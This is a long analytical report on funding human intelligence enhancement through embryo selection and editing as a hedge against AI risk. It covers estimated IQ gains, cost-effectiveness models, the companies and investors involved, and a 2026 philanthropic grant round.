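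Published estimates differ almost entirely because they use different values of R and different numbers of embryos. The figure Mother Jones cited, about 2.5 points from five embryos, comes from a 2019 *Cell* paper by Karavani and colleagues. They derived it from selective breeding theory and checked the theory against data from large families, according to *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*. By that essay's own calculation, selecting from ten embryos would gain at most 6 points, even with the best score that this kind of genetic data could produce.

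Companies claim larger gains. Herasight entered the market in 2025 with an IQ predictor worth 6 to 9 points, according to *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*. Its rival Nucleus Genomics gives a figure of 14.3 points, as Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reported in November 2026. That figure, from a technical document Nucleus published that September, is the expected gap between the highest and lowest predictions among ten embryos. Parents who didn't use the service would get an average embryo, not the worst one, and the best of ten gains 7.2 points over the average by the company's own method.

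Nucleus tested its model on about 40,000 siblings in UK Biobank, a large British medical database, and reported that it explained about 19 per cent of the variation in their cognitive scores. Using that figure, the formula gives 7.1 points for the best of ten and 14.2 for the gap, so the arithmetic is correct if the model is as accurate as Nucleus reports.

| Estimate | Share of IQ differences explained (R) | Embryos | Average gain |
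|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom, upper limit | 50% | 10 | 11.5 points |
| Branwen, upper limit | 33% | 10 | 9 points |
| Branwen, best score of 2016 | about 3% (implied) | 10 | 3 points |
| Karavani and colleagues, 2019 | about 4% (implied) | 5 | 2.5 points |
| *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, upper limit | 14% | 10 | 6 points |
| Nucleus, 2026, as reported by Radar Digital | 19% | 10 | 7.2 points |

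Noisy tests may explain why Nucleus's 19 per cent is higher than the supposed limit of 14 per cent. Branwen notes that the UK Biobank reasoning test has only 13 questions and a test-retest reliability of 0.65, so about a third of the variation in scores is luck on the day, which no genetic score can predict. If the 14 per cent limit came from tests of similar quality, dividing it by 0.65 gives a limit of about 22 per cent for the underlying ability.

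Nobody can yet check these estimates against the children's adult IQs. The first baby whose parents' clinic used polygenic scores was born in mid-2020, so the earliest adult results are more than ten years away. In September 2026 the National Advertising Division, the American advertising industry's own watchdog, recommended that Nucleus change or drop some of its claims. It concluded that the company had not shown it could accurately identify the embryo with the highest adult IQ. Nucleus said it would appeal. A score that cannot accurately identify that embryo can still raise the average IQ of the children born.

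Losses during IVF affect the expected gain far more than the dispute over accuracy does. Branwen estimates that parents typically have about five embryos. Some are abnormal or don't survive freezing, others fail to implant, and some pregnancies end in miscarriage, so parents often don't get their first choice. In Branwen's model, the 3-point gain predicted for ten embryos using the 2016 score fell to 0.39 and 0.68 points in two real groups of patients. The same proportional losses would cut Nucleus's 7.2 points to between 0.9 and 1.6.

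### What the points are worth, and to whom

Studies in labour economics typically find that one more IQ point is associated with about 1 per cent higher wages. Shulman and Bostrom cite a study that valued one point, for an American newborn, at $2,783 to $13,744. The range depends on how fast wages grow and how heavily one discounts future earnings. Branwen adjusts that range for inflation to $3,270 to $16,151 in 2016 dollars and compares it with the cost of testing embryos, then about $1,500 plus $200 per embryo for parents already having IVF. The average family lost $358 at the low value of a point and gained a net $6,230 at the high value.

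Better polygenic scores have probably made embryo selection more cost-effective. Testing five embryos would cost $2,500 at 2016 prices, so a gain of one IQ point would pay for itself even at the low estimate of a point's value. That gives parents a reason to buy the service, but it doesn't justify a subsidy from donors. Removing lead would probably add IQ points far more cheaply.

Higher earnings are also a poor measure of safety from AI. If embryo selection raises a programmer's earnings by 7 per cent, the economists count the same benefit whether she works on alignment, mobile games or making AI more powerful. Their method adds up small gains across many people, but the case for enhancement depends on a few people with extraordinary ability.

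A small rise in average IQ causes a large proportional increase in the number of people with very high IQs, because so few people are at the top end of the bell curve. In a country with 4 million births a year, 1 per cent of them through IVF (roughly the American share in 2016), about 1,700 of each year's children would reach an IQ of 150 without enhancement, including 17 of the IVF children. If every IVF child gained the full 7.2 points, the 17 would rise to about 87. That is a fivefold increase among IVF children but only a 4 per cent increase among all children born that year, and they would not be adults for 18 years.

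Shulman and Bostrom concluded that embryo selection on its own might have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years. They expected one generation of selection to be "socially negligible" if only IVF patients used it, with the controversy mattering more than the direct effects. They thought very large changes would also require eggs and sperm made from stem cells.

Branwen offers rough prices for these stronger methods. Making hundreds of eggs from a woman's cells and choosing among the embryos might cost from $5,000 to more than $100,000 and add 15 to 30 points in practice. Iterated embryo selection would turn the best embryos back into stem cells, make new eggs and sperm from them, and repeat the cycle perhaps a dozen times in the laboratory. It could in theory add far more, and Branwen guesses it would cost $1 million to $100 million. Building a whole genome chemically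 might cost $30 million to $1 billion.

These would be the costs of using the technology once it exists. If a thousand families each needed their own run of iterated selection, the total cost would be between $1 billion and $100 billion, although many families could share a run if they accepted children who weren't genetically theirs. Donors are being asked to fund the research needed to make the technology safe, which would cost extra.

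### A price for the risk averted

A donor worried about AI needs an estimate in the same unit as for alignment or governance grants: the cost of lowering existential risk by 0.01 percentage points. For enhancement it can be built by multiplying four inputs:

risk averted = years gained × risk averted per year gained × chance that the technology works × chance that enhanced people avert the catastrophe

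"Years gained" is how much sooner the grant brings the technology. The risk averted per year gained is calculated from the hazard rate for AGI. Each probability must be conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded. The last one should also include only catastrophes that nobody else would have prevented. If enhanced people had a 40 per cent chance of solving alignment by year 40, but ordinary researchers would have solved it by then in half of those cases, the last probability should be 20 per cent.

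In an invented example, a donor gives $10 million to germline research, which brings the technology forward by 0.1 year, or about five weeks. The donor estimates that the technology has a 50 per cent chance of working and that enhanced people would have a 20 per cent chance of averting a catastrophe that would otherwise happen. Without the extra money, enhanced people would make the world safe in year 50, and enough grants like this would bring that forward to year 40.

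At a hazard rate of 5 per cent, moving safety from year 50 to year 40 would avert 5.16 percentage points of risk if success were certain, or 0.516 points for each year gained. The grant therefore averts

0.1 × 0.516 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.00516 points

At that rate, 0.01 points cost about $19 million. The same calculation gives $104 million at a hazard rate of 10 per cent and $8.4 billion at 20 per cent.

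The next table adds a bet on adult enhancement, also with invented numbers. This bet is one-fifth as likely to work, but it doesn't require waiting for children to grow up, so the grant helps bring safety forward from year 30 to year 20. Everything else stays the same.

| Hazard rate per year | Germline: 50% chance of working, years 40 to 50 | Adult: 10% chance of working, years 20 to 30 |
|---|---|---|
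| 5% | $19 million | $35 million |
| 10% | $104 million | $63 million |
| 20% | $8.4 billion | $490 million |

The germline grant is cheaper at 5 per cent, but the adult grant is cheaper at 10 per cent, despite its much worse odds. Donors who agree about the biology could therefore still disagree about which laboratory to fund.

At a hazard rate of 5 per cent, both grants compare well with the $100 million that Linch Zhang was comfortable paying. At 10 per cent, both are close to that figure, and at 20 per cent the germline grant is far too expensive. The rough range for direct work was $25 million to $2.5 billion, so neither kind of spending is clearly better.

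The example treats every AGI as a catastrophe. If half of them would turn out well and end the danger, all six prices would double. Benson-Tilsen's forecast, which doesn't need that correction, gives a price of about $16 million for the germline grant.

### Which inputs matter most

The table below starts from the germline grant at a 10 per cent hazard rate, which costs $104 million per 0.01 points, and changes one input at a time. The ranges are also guesses, but a reasonable person could believe the value at either end of each.

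| Input | Range, from cautious to hopeful | Price of 0.01 points | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard rate | 20% to 5% a year | $8.4 billion to $19 million | Many forecasts, which disagree |
| Years gained from $10 million | 0.01 to 1 | $1 billion to $10 million | Almost none |
| Chance that enhanced people avert the catastrophe | 5% to 50% | $420 million to $42 million | Indirect, from studies of gifted people |
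| Chance that the technology works | 20% to 80% | $260 million to $65 million | Human genetics, cell and animal experiments |

The price is more than $800 billion with every input at its cautious end and about $500,000 with every input at its hopeful end. Because the estimate can vary by a factor of more than a million, a donor can't use it to decide whether enhancement is better than a grant to a policy group, but can use it to see which beliefs they would need to hold to think so.

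The hazard rate has the largest effect on the estimates, and it is the input donors can learn most about from other people's work. Even with a 10 per cent hazard rate, a 30-year AI pause that was certain to start soon would cut the price of the germline grant from $104 million to about $4 million. If the pause has only a one in ten chance, the price is $32 million. For a donor with a strong view about whether governments will stop AI, that view is therefore more informative than evidence from genetics.

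It is much harder to estimate how much sooner the technology would be finished with an extra $10 million. A rough estimate is possible if the technology needs a fixed amount of paid work and only a lack of money holds it up. Extra money then brings the finish forward by the time the field would otherwise have taken to spend that amount near the end. If the field is spending $100 million a year by then, $10 million saves 0.1 year, which is the figure in the example. If investors arrive and annual spending reaches $1 billion, the same grant saves less than four days.

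A grant can do much better than this if other people are waiting for its result. If an early experiment in monkeys convinced investors two years sooner, it might bring the whole field forward by most of those two years. A grant can also save no time, for instance if it produces better polygenic scores while everyone is waiting for a way to make healthy eggs. So the average cost of gaining a year matters less than whether other work is waiting on the experiment being funded. To find that out, a donor would have to ask several stem-cell biologists.

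Past progress is a poor guide here. Branwen says stem-cell and egg research have no clear cost curves to extrapolate, and points out that people once expected human cloning soon but, as far as anyone knows, it has never happened. In 2019, by contrast, researchers raised the number of repeated edits in one cell from about 60 to about 2,600, which nobody had forecast, although it is unclear whether that will ever help to make thousands of different edits safely. The cost of building DNA has fallen much more smoothly, and the trend suggested that a well-funded project could afford a whole human genome by about 2035. But industry is already driving that cost down, so $10 million from a philanthropist would probably bring that date forward only slightly.

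The evidence on whether the technology can work is better. Farmers have long bred animals for complex traits, and Branwen reports that the most advanced cattle breeders already use embryo selection. Studies of siblings also show that polygenic scores predict differences within families. But raising human intelligence by 50 points would take it far beyond the range in which anyone has tested a score. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* also describes a worrying puzzle from one analysis of UK Biobank. Variants that seemed to raise IQ through a child's own genes tended to go with lower IQ when their effect came through the parents. The essay concludes only that some unknown distortion may be affecting the scores, not that the genes really work in opposite directions.

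The best evidence on whether enhanced people would avert a catastrophe is that gifted children often become productive scientists. Nobody knows how to use this to estimate the probability that enhanced people would solve alignment.

Because the inputs are so uncertain, the correct way for donors to combine their guesses is to average the risk averted, not the prices. For someone who thinks hazard rates of 5, 10 and 20 per cent are equally likely, averaging the germline benefits gives about 0.002 points per $10 million, or $49 million for 0.01 points. Averaging the three germline prices would instead give $2.9 billion. But averaging the benefits also makes the result depend mostly on the optimistic guesses, with about 84 per cent of the benefit coming from the 5 per cent case. Adding even a small chance that $10 million gains ten years would dominate the result, so it matters whether there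 is any reason to believe in that chance.

### If enhancement speeds up AI

These cost estimates all assume that enhancement does no harm. The most serious possible harm is that it brings AGI forward, either because AI companies hurry in response or because some enhanced people become AI developers.

In the hazard model, a programme that moves safety from year 50 to year 40 shortens the dangerous period by a fifth. This benefit is cancelled if the programme also spurs companies enough to raise the annual chance of AGI during those 40 years by about a quarter, for example from 5 per cent to 6.2 per cent. A few biology laboratories are very unlikely to influence companies that much when they are already racing one another for profit. A government programme to breed geniuses might, especially if rival governments saw it as a threat.

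A bigger concern is that enhanced people may work on AI themselves. In Benson-Tilsen's detailed model, their alignment research takes an average of 20 years once they are ready to start. If enough of them join AI companies during those years to raise the hazard rate from 5 to 10 per cent, moving safety from year 50 to year 40 averts only 1.7 points of risk instead of 5.2, and the price of the germline grant rises from $19 million to $57 million. Even these figures hold only if nobody else can solve the problem. If ordinary researchers or a treaty would have prevented the catastrophe given more time, enhanced people who brought AGI forward could make the world less safe overall.

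How likely this is depends on why AGI has taken so long. If AI has stalled because researchers lack some important ideas, as Benson-Tilsen expects, a generation of brilliant people may supply those ideas to AI companies. AI research would also offer them high pay and quick feedback, whereas they might work on alignment for decades without knowing whether they were right. Under an enforced ban, they would have much less opportunity to do harm. This is another reason to treat enhancement as a complement to a pause, and it weakens the case for funding enhancement in the hope that AI stalls.

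AI may also be doing most AI research by the time enhanced people grow up. They would then do little to speed up that research, but they would probably have little left to contribute to alignment either.

### Comparisons with AI safety grants

Hardly anyone has published a numerical comparison between enhancement and AI safety grants. Benson-Tilsen's model of intervening sooner estimates how much risk each year gained would avert, but not how much it would cost to gain a year. The appeal for the Berkeley Genomics Project ranks germline enhancement highly but doesn't estimate the cost of the risk reduction. Because the appeal is a request for donations, its ranking is an advocate's opinion. The Center for AI Safety's model compares field-building programmes only with one another.

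Benson-Tilsen has come closest to a comparison by asking people whether they would rather be the 3,000th person working on AI safety, the 300th on AI regulation or the third on accelerating enhancement. If every doubling of either field lowered existential risk by the same amount, the third person working on enhancement would reduce that risk a thousand times as much as the 3,000th working on AI safety.

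That last condition is doubtful. Going from three people to six wouldn't double the speed at which enhancement arrives, because most of the necessary biology comes from scientists studying infertility, stem cells and disease, rather than from the three people deliberately trying to speed up enhancement. Those three may find experiments that nobody else would do, but counting only them greatly exaggerates how much the next person can add.

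A donor could improve these estimates fairly cheaply by asking a dozen stem-cell biologists, including some with no interest in enhancement, how much sooner particular experiments would happen with another $10 million and which later work depends on them. Their answers might still differ by a factor of ten, but current estimates differ by a factor of a hundred. Donors who expect a hazard rate of 20 per cent and no pause needn't consider germline research, because even a grant that sped it up by a full year would leave the price above $800 million.

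## Who is investing in embryo screening and editing companies, and for what?

A grant for enhancement saves less time if investors are already paying for the same experiments. Investors have begun funding embryo companies, but mostly ones with aims other than enhancement. The largest known investment in embryo editing is about $30 million, and the company that raised it says it only wants to prevent disease. Another company, whose founders openly linked embryo editing to the danger from AI, has closed for lack of money.

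Investors may want to prevent inherited disease, to sell parents a way to have taller or smarter children, or to produce people who can deal with AI. Their motive matters to a donor because it affects which experiments a company pays for. Preventing sickle cell disease means changing one gene reliably in every cell of an embryo. Raising intelligence a lot would mean making changes at hundreds or thousands of places in the genome, and a company that doesn't intend to do that has no reason to learn how.

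### Bootstrap Bio and the AI motive

In 2023 Chase Denecke and Ben Korpan wrote a widely read essay on whether gene editing could raise intelligence. According to Mother Jones, they argued that very few people have the intellect to protect the world from a dangerous AGI, and that everyone's life depends on whether a few hundred engineers and mathematicians can learn to control such machines. They started the California company Bootstrap Bio around the end of that year.

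*'Superbabies' Startup Seeks Funds for Controversial Gene Editing Push* (Alexander and Swetlitz, 2025) reports that the company first planned to edit the genes of adults and later turned to reproductive cells. That was an odd change for a company worried about AI, since it added about 20 years to the wait before the people it enhanced could help. Its public pitch also began to sound more like one for an ordinary product. On its website, the company asked why only the smart should have access to smart genes, according to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance*. Denecke said on a podcast that preventing illness wasn't enough and that the company wanted to make people's lives better.

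Bootstrap was looking for money in June 2025. Its early investors included Malcolm and Simone Collins, a couple who campaign for higher birth rates. By spring 2026, Denecke had told Mother Jones that the company had stopped operating for lack of funding.

This company's failure is weak evidence that investors won't fund enhancement as an answer to AI. A criminal case against its former chief science officer, which began in September 2025 and was unrelated to gene editing, may also have put investors off. Still, the AI motive is hard to sell to anyone who wants a profit. Someone who expects AGI by 2033 has little reason to buy shares in a company whose first customers' children would start work in the 2050s.

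### The companies that promise only to prevent disease

Preventive has raised much more. KTVU's *Bay Area scientist launches new company with sights on gene-edited babies* reports that Preventive had almost $30 million in private funding when its co-founder Lucas Harrington announced it in October 2025. Harrington had previously co-founded the biotechnology company Mammoth Biosciences and trained in the laboratory of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Preventive is a public benefit corporation, meaning it aims to do some good as well as make a profit.

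*Genetically Engineered Babies Are Banned* (Glazer, Long and Marcus, 2025) named Preventive's backers as OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, his husband Oliver Mulherin, and Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. It also reported that Preventive's executives had privately said that a couple with a genetic disease was interested in taking part. Harrington called this inaccurate and says the company won't try to produce a baby until research has shown that editing is safe.

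That research may happen abroad. Preventive has considered the United Arab Emirates, where embryo editing is legal. According to Futurism, Harrington says American law forces the company to look elsewhere because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can't consider an application for a human trial.

Cathy Tie's companies have made similar promises about disease. Tie left college at 18 with a grant from the investor Peter Thiel to build a genetic testing company. In 2025 she and Eriona Hysolli, who had led biological research at a company trying to revive extinct animals, announced Manhattan Genomics, initially called Manhattan Project. They planned to begin with mice and move on to primates, human cells and finally human embryos. Tie told NPR in *The quest to create gene-edited babies gets a reboot* (2025) that they would go no further than preventing disease. The company didn't disclose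 its investors or how much they had given.

Manhattan Genomics shut down in March 2026. Tie blamed a conflict between the co-founders, so the closure is little evidence about whether investors wanted to fund the company. She started Origin Genomics the same month. In its launch statement, the new company says it will work only in the United States and is "solely focused on research" into severe inherited diseases. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) reports that by September it was testing its methods on cells in New York.

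| Company | Founders | Money and named backers | Stated aim | Last reported state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap Bio | Chase Denecke and Ben Korpan | Malcolm and Simone Collins | Better health and enhancement, including intelligence | Closed by spring 2026 for lack of funding |
| Preventive | Lucas Harrington (co-founder) | About $30 million; Altman, Mulherin and Armstrong | Preventing disease | Active in May 2026 |
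| Manhattan Genomics | Cathy Tie and Eriona Hysolli | Not disclosed | Preventing disease | Closed in March 2026 |
| Origin Genomics | Cathy Tie | None named at launch | Correcting severe inherited disease | Active in September 2026 |

### Is there a market for preventing disease?

Fyodor Urnov, who develops gene-editing treatments at the University of California, Berkeley, told Mother Jones that embryo editors are deceiving themselves and the public, and that their sole purpose is "baby improvement".

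His main reason is that parents at risk already have a good alternative in embryo testing, which he described on KQED's *Bay Area Startups Want to Make Genetically Engineered Babies*. Suppose each parent carries one faulty copy of a gene and a child needs two to become ill. On average, only one in four of their embryos will have the disease, so a clinic can test several and implant a healthy one. Editing is necessary only if every embryo would inherit the disease, as when both parents have two faulty copies.

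Very few couples are in that position. Undark cites a 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders that estimated that fewer than a dozen American births a year could benefit. There may be 200 such couples in India for the blood disorder beta thalassemia, and thousands in sub-Saharan Africa for sickle cell disease, but many of them would struggle to pay for IVF.

Harrington has suggested that editing could one day cost as little as $2,000 to $5,000 per IVF cycle. At $5,000 each, a dozen American births a year would bring in $60,000, and Preventive's investors would need 500 years to recover $30 million even if the company had no costs. Preventive could charge far more, since some gene therapies for adults and children cost millions per patient. But at $1 million each, the dozen births would still bring in only $12 million a year.

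So an investor who hopes for a large profit must expect many more customers, though the company wouldn't have to sell intelligence to get them. Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who advises Preventive, thinks that if editing proves safe, doctors could offer it to couples who produce too few embryos to discard any. Companies could also sell protection against common diseases. About 96,000 American births in 2023 followed IVF, and if each of those families paid $5,000, the total would be $480 million a year.

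According to a news report republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns against embryo editing, Preventive's research could cover adding beneficial genes as well as correcting harmful ones, with the goal of preventing disease. Adding beneficial genes is hard to classify as either prevention or enhancement. A gene variant that keeps cholesterol unusually low, for example, prevents heart disease but also gives a healthy child an advantage that most people lack. Preventive could therefore give children considerable advantages of this kind while keeping to its goal of preventing disease.

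Urnov is therefore right that the rarest and most sympathetic cases can't support an industry, but this doesn't show that Harrington or Tie is secretly trying to make smarter babies. They may be aiming at common diseases, or they may have overestimated demand. Preventive's backers can also afford to lose $30 million on something they think is worthwhile.

Max Berry, a co-founder of Nucleostream, reaches the same conclusion as Urnov and approves of it. At a conference near Berkeley in June 2025, he said there wasn't really any benefit in using embryo editing to cure disease, because screening can already prevent nearly all such cases. One of his slides described germline modification as "Only for Enhancement". He guessed that 99 per cent of the people in the room wanted smarter babies or something similar.

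Berry also said that a well-funded group could probably implant edited embryos in another country within 12 to 24 months. This estimate is only for implanting the embryos and doesn't cover whether the children would be healthy, let alone highly intelligent. Amato estimated that same month that the technology was three to five years from being ready for patients. In an editorial a month earlier, three professional societies for gene and cell therapy had said that understanding the risks would take much more than a decade.

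### Screening companies already have something to sell

Embryo screening has a simpler business model than embryo editing because it is legal in the United States and parents already buy it. Kian Sadeghi founded Nucleus Genomics after a cousin died in her sleep at 15, probably from a treatable inherited heart condition. Founders Fund, Thiel's investment firm, led an early $3.5 million funding round. Nucleus has charged $5,999 for a service that covers intelligence and eye colour as well as disease, according to Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby*. Futurism later reported a price of $9,999.

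Noor Siddiqui, who founded Orchid, also began her career with a fellowship from Thiel. Orchid says it doesn't screen for IQ, although it does screen for intellectual disability and autism. Herasight does predict IQ, but its communications director, Jonathan Anomaly, told Mother Jones that looking at an embryo's IQ prediction on its own is "borderline nonsense" and that parents should consider serious health risks first. He said some clients care a lot about IQ and others not at all.

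These companies mix disease prevention with enhancement because their customers want both. A couple already paying for IVF may come because of a family history of cancer and also look at the IQ predictions. The business does not depend on AI being dangerous, and its customers have no reason to want a child who will work on alignment. But the companies pay for better predictions, which a programme of strong enhancement could also use.

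### What the investors say they want

Armstrong has spoken about embryo technology more openly than most. In June 2025 he said he wanted to invest in embryo editing and cited polls showing public support for using it against serious disease. He has also described a future IVF clinic that would make thousands of eggs from a client's skin or blood cells, screen the embryos and edit the client's favourite. He calls this the "Gattaca stack", after a film about a society that discriminates against people without improved genes. According to KQED, he has talked privately about increasing children's bone density. These remarks suggest that he is interested in enhancement as well as medicine, but none of them are about AI.

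Altman connected enhancement with AI long before he invested in Preventive. In 2017 he wrote that superhuman AI, genetic enhancement and brain–machine interfaces were all going to happen, and that humans could either give rise to digital intelligence and then fade away or work out "what a successful merge looks like". Hoping that people will keep up with AI by merging with it is very different from wanting cleverer people to solve alignment before anyone builds superhuman AI. His 2017 comments also don't show why he or Mulherin invested in a company that says it works only on disease.

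Among investors, Malcolm Collins has stated the AI motive most clearly. He told Mother Jones that either human cognitive ability improves significantly or "we're all goners", because our machines now mean that we have to prove our worth. But he also wants to counter falling birth rates, and Simone Collins talks about parents' right to give their children every advantage. Even Bootstrap's backers thus had several reasons to invest, and concern about AI might not have been enough by itself.

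Thiel funded MIRI, where Benson-Tilsen worked on alignment, as well as Nucleus and the early careers of Siddiqui and Tie. These connections don't show that he had a plan. A grant that helps a teenager leave college supports the person rather than a particular company, and Tie didn't announce an embryo-editing company until about ten years later.

Other investors talk about disease. Michelle Lynn Hall, a partner in a life-sciences fund, supports a more liberal approach to embryo editing because she thinks curing a disease early is more humane than curing it late.

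Public statements like these are weak evidence, because disease prevention is by far the least controversial reason to edit an embryo. Someone who wanted smarter children would have good reason to talk about preventing disease instead. Claims about AI can be just as unreliable. He Jiankui, the Chinese scientist who went to prison after creating the first gene-edited babies, has written that AI threatens humanity and that "we must fight back by gene editing". But he also says that his current work, at a private laboratory that keeps its funding secret, aims only to cure disease.

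Companies' spending is better evidence of their aims. Origin's stated research plan covers making edits more accurate, getting the same edit into every cell, and finding unintended changes elsewhere in the genome. A company that wanted to enhance intelligence would have to do all this too, so the plan is compatible with that aim. But such a company would also have to learn how to make a large number of edits in one embryo without harming it, and Origin's plan doesn't list that.

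One organisation, Benson-Tilsen's Berkeley Genomics Project, does bring the AI motive and private money together. It organised the June 2025 conference where Berry spoke, which about 100 people attended. Benson-Tilsen told Undark that one goal was to get investors talking to companies and scientists talking to entrepreneurs. If this works, people worried about AI could direct some investment towards strong enhancement without paying for the research themselves. However, Bootstrap failed within a year of the conference, which isn't encouraging.

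### Why the field depends on private money

US federal law bans government funding for research on human embryos. A second provision, which Congress has attached to spending bills every year for about a decade, stops the FDA from considering any clinical study that involves edited embryos. Scientists can still edit embryos in a laboratory with private money, but they can't legally use an edited embryo to start a pregnancy.

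Some scientists are glad of the investors' interest. Amato told NPR that money from technology entrepreneurs would be welcome because the National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of medical research in the United States, doesn't typically support embryo research. Jennifer Denbow, who studies reproductive technology at California Polytechnic State University, worries that the people who pay will decide where the research goes. She wouldn't take the companies' promises at face value, because she thinks much of the money comes from people whose ultimate interest is intelligence.

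In the most important recent experiment, reported in June 2026, Dieter Egli's team at Columbia University edited human embryos with base editing, a newer technique that changes single letters of DNA without cutting both strands. *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the research is supported by Nucleus, a company that makes its money from choosing among embryos rather than editing them.

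Base editing gave much better results than Egli's earlier work. In an experiment that began in 2020, his team used ordinary CRISPR to try to repair a gene that causes blindness. About half the embryos failed to repair themselves properly, and some had damage to a whole chromosome. *这项研究刚挂出预印本，科学界就吵了起来* (莫, 2026) explains that the team found no such widespread damage with base editing. Base editing changed one gene that affects cholesterol and another that helps to make fetal haemoglobin, and in some embryos it changed both.

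Some of the embryos were still mosaics, with the edit in some cells and not in others. This is a serious problem for any clinic, because only a few cells can safely be removed for testing and the rest may be different. Egli warned against thinking that the technique was ready for doctors to use. Alexis Komor, a pioneer of genome editing, called the work a "gateway" to enhancement. It does bring enhancement closer, but it involved changing only two genes, and a large gain in intelligence would require changing hundreds or thousands.

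Companies also face a legal obstacle that universities don't. The Broad Institute, which licenses base editing and a related method, prime editing, told Undark that its written licences prohibit any use for human germline modification. Non-profit institutions don't need a written licence for internal research. One of the inventors of prime editing advises Preventive, but that doesn't give the company permission to sell it. More investment won't remove this obstacle unless the Broad Institute changes its terms or companies find other tools.

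### How much money is involved?

Mother Jones, citing the market research firm Astute Analytica, reports that $36.5 billion flowed into genetic-optimisation startups in 2024, but that figure almost certainly doesn't measure investment in these companies. It would be more than a thousand times Preventive's funding and about 20 times what donors gave to direct AI safety work in 2026.

Minter, an analyst at the investment bank William Blair, counts 141 gene-editing companies, most of which have nothing to do with embryos. Together they raised a little over $4 billion in 2025, about a third of which went to private companies. The total grew by 24.5 per cent, which implies that they raised about $3.3 billion in 2024. This count may leave out embryo-screening companies, but Nucleus's early round was only $3.5 million, so they are very unlikely to account for a gap of $33 billion. The larger figure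 is probably an estimate of annual sales in a much broader market, such as fertility treatment or genetic testing.

Known private investment in embryo editing is therefore in the tens of millions of dollars, most of it in Preventive. This funding may also be unreliable. Mother Jones notes that the field's best-known backers, who also include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, are all heavily invested in AI, so a stall in AI could shrink this funding too.

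Brain implants attract far more money. Elon Musk's company Neuralink announced a $650 million funding round in June 2025, more than 20 times what Preventive has raised. Altman later helped to found a rival, Merge Labs, which announced about $250 million in January 2026. Musk has long said that implants could help people keep up with AI, so investors are willing to back a company with that ambition. But Neuralink's first users are people with paralysis, who can benefit from an implant with far fewer connections than enhancement would probably need. The FDA has also allowed Neuralink to run human trials, whereas American law prevents an embryo-editing company from testing its first product. An investor in Neuralink can therefore hope for a profitable medical device within a few years even if enhancement never works.

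## How neglected is enhancement, and what would philanthropy add?

Philanthropists have offered far less money for enhancement than investors have. Their main commitment is a 2026 grant round called Human Self-Enhancement and Empowerment, for which Jaan Tallinn expects to provide $2–4 million through the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

### Tallinn's enhancement round

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* divides an expected $20–40 million into a main round of $14–28 million and three theme rounds of $2–4 million each, on climate change, animal welfare and enhancement. Enhancement gets about a tenth of the money. The organisers chose themes that earlier rounds may have overlooked, so the amount reflects a wish to try new areas as much as a judgement that enhancement is a good way to reduce AI risk.

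In its rationale, the Survival and Flourishing Fund compares enhancement to eyeglasses, paper and antibiotics, and warns that AI could replace the human species if people aren't careful. It hopes that greater intelligence will offer "an alternative path for humans to keep pace with AI", economically and ecologically. This is a much more ambitious aim than producing people who can solve alignment, which might take only a few hundred brilliant researchers. To keep pace, humans would have to compete indefinitely with software that improves every few months.

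The round also covers more than intelligence, so strong enhancement may get only part of the $2–4 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund looked for evaluators with expertise in stem cells, mRNA treatments, brain–computer interfaces, brain preservation and scanning, and ways of improving people with AI. It will also fund philosophical work on how people should use these technologies.

An applicant normally needs a Speculation Grant first, which is an early payment that usually arrives within a month. One of a group of people picked by Tallinn or a Fund adviser approves it. The evaluators, called Recommenders, must at least skim every application that has received one. Tallinn estimates how much money to entrust to each Recommender's judgement, and software combines this with the Recommenders' estimates of what each further dollar would do.

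The Survival and Flourishing Fund's system favours projects that at least one Recommender is excited about over projects that everybody mildly likes. This suits a controversial field, because a sceptical majority can't block a grant if Tallinn trusts the person who wants to make it. In 2025 the fund recommended $667,000 for the company Ovelle Bio, although at least two Recommenders publicly disowned the decision.

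Applications closed on 8 July. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to announce its recommendations by the end of November and to pay by the end of March 2027, but a search in early December found no list of recipients. The total could exceed $4 million. According to the Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, its main 2024 round paid out $19.9 million after an estimate of $5–15 million. A closer precedent is a smaller themed round that year, on hardware for verifying how people use AI chips, which came to $4.1 million after an estimate of $1–4 million.

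### What Benson-Tilsen wants to fund

Benson-Tilsen, one of the Recommenders, doesn't have the final say, but his enthusiasm might be enough to get a project funded. He has said publicly that he is most interested in technology that could make people world-class geniuses, and much less interested in small gains unless they are fairly likely to be real.

His ideal applicant would describe a specific technology, give a detailed technical plan for building it, analyse the main obstacles and propose work on one of them. He admits this is unrealistic and would settle for part of it. For germline enhancement, his list includes the chemical marks that eggs and sperm need, the selection and transfer of individual chromosomes, and tiny fluid channels for handling single cells. He is open to brain implants and adult gene editing but sceptical of both. He would have to change his mind about safety before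 backing brain emulation, even though the Fund sought a Recommender who knew about brain scanning.

He also wants applicants to find the neglected part of a plan and leave the rest to fields that are already making good progress. This is sensible advice for a fund of this size. At the rate assumed in the earlier cost-effectiveness example, where $10 million saved 0.1 year, a $3 million round would bring strong enhancement forward by only 11 days. A round that size can do much better only by paying for experiments that other people's work is waiting on.

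Benson-Tilsen has written much of the case for enhancement, listed projects that need money, and joined the people who choose between them. Having one person in all three roles shows how few people work on the subject. It also means that if Benson-Tilsen is wrong about the biology, for instance about how much adult methods could achieve, the same mistake may affect both the arguments and the grants.

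### The Berkeley Genomics Project

Benson-Tilsen runs the Berkeley Genomics Project with his co-founder Rachel Reid, who concentrates on events. The project's ultimate goal, according to its request for donations, *Accelerating strong human germline genomic engineering to make lots of geniuses*, is to reduce existential risk. It plans to argue publicly for germline engineering, work out how to do it safely, help write ethical guidelines and laws, and bring funders, scientists and entrepreneurs together. Neither founder trained as a biologist or geneticist.

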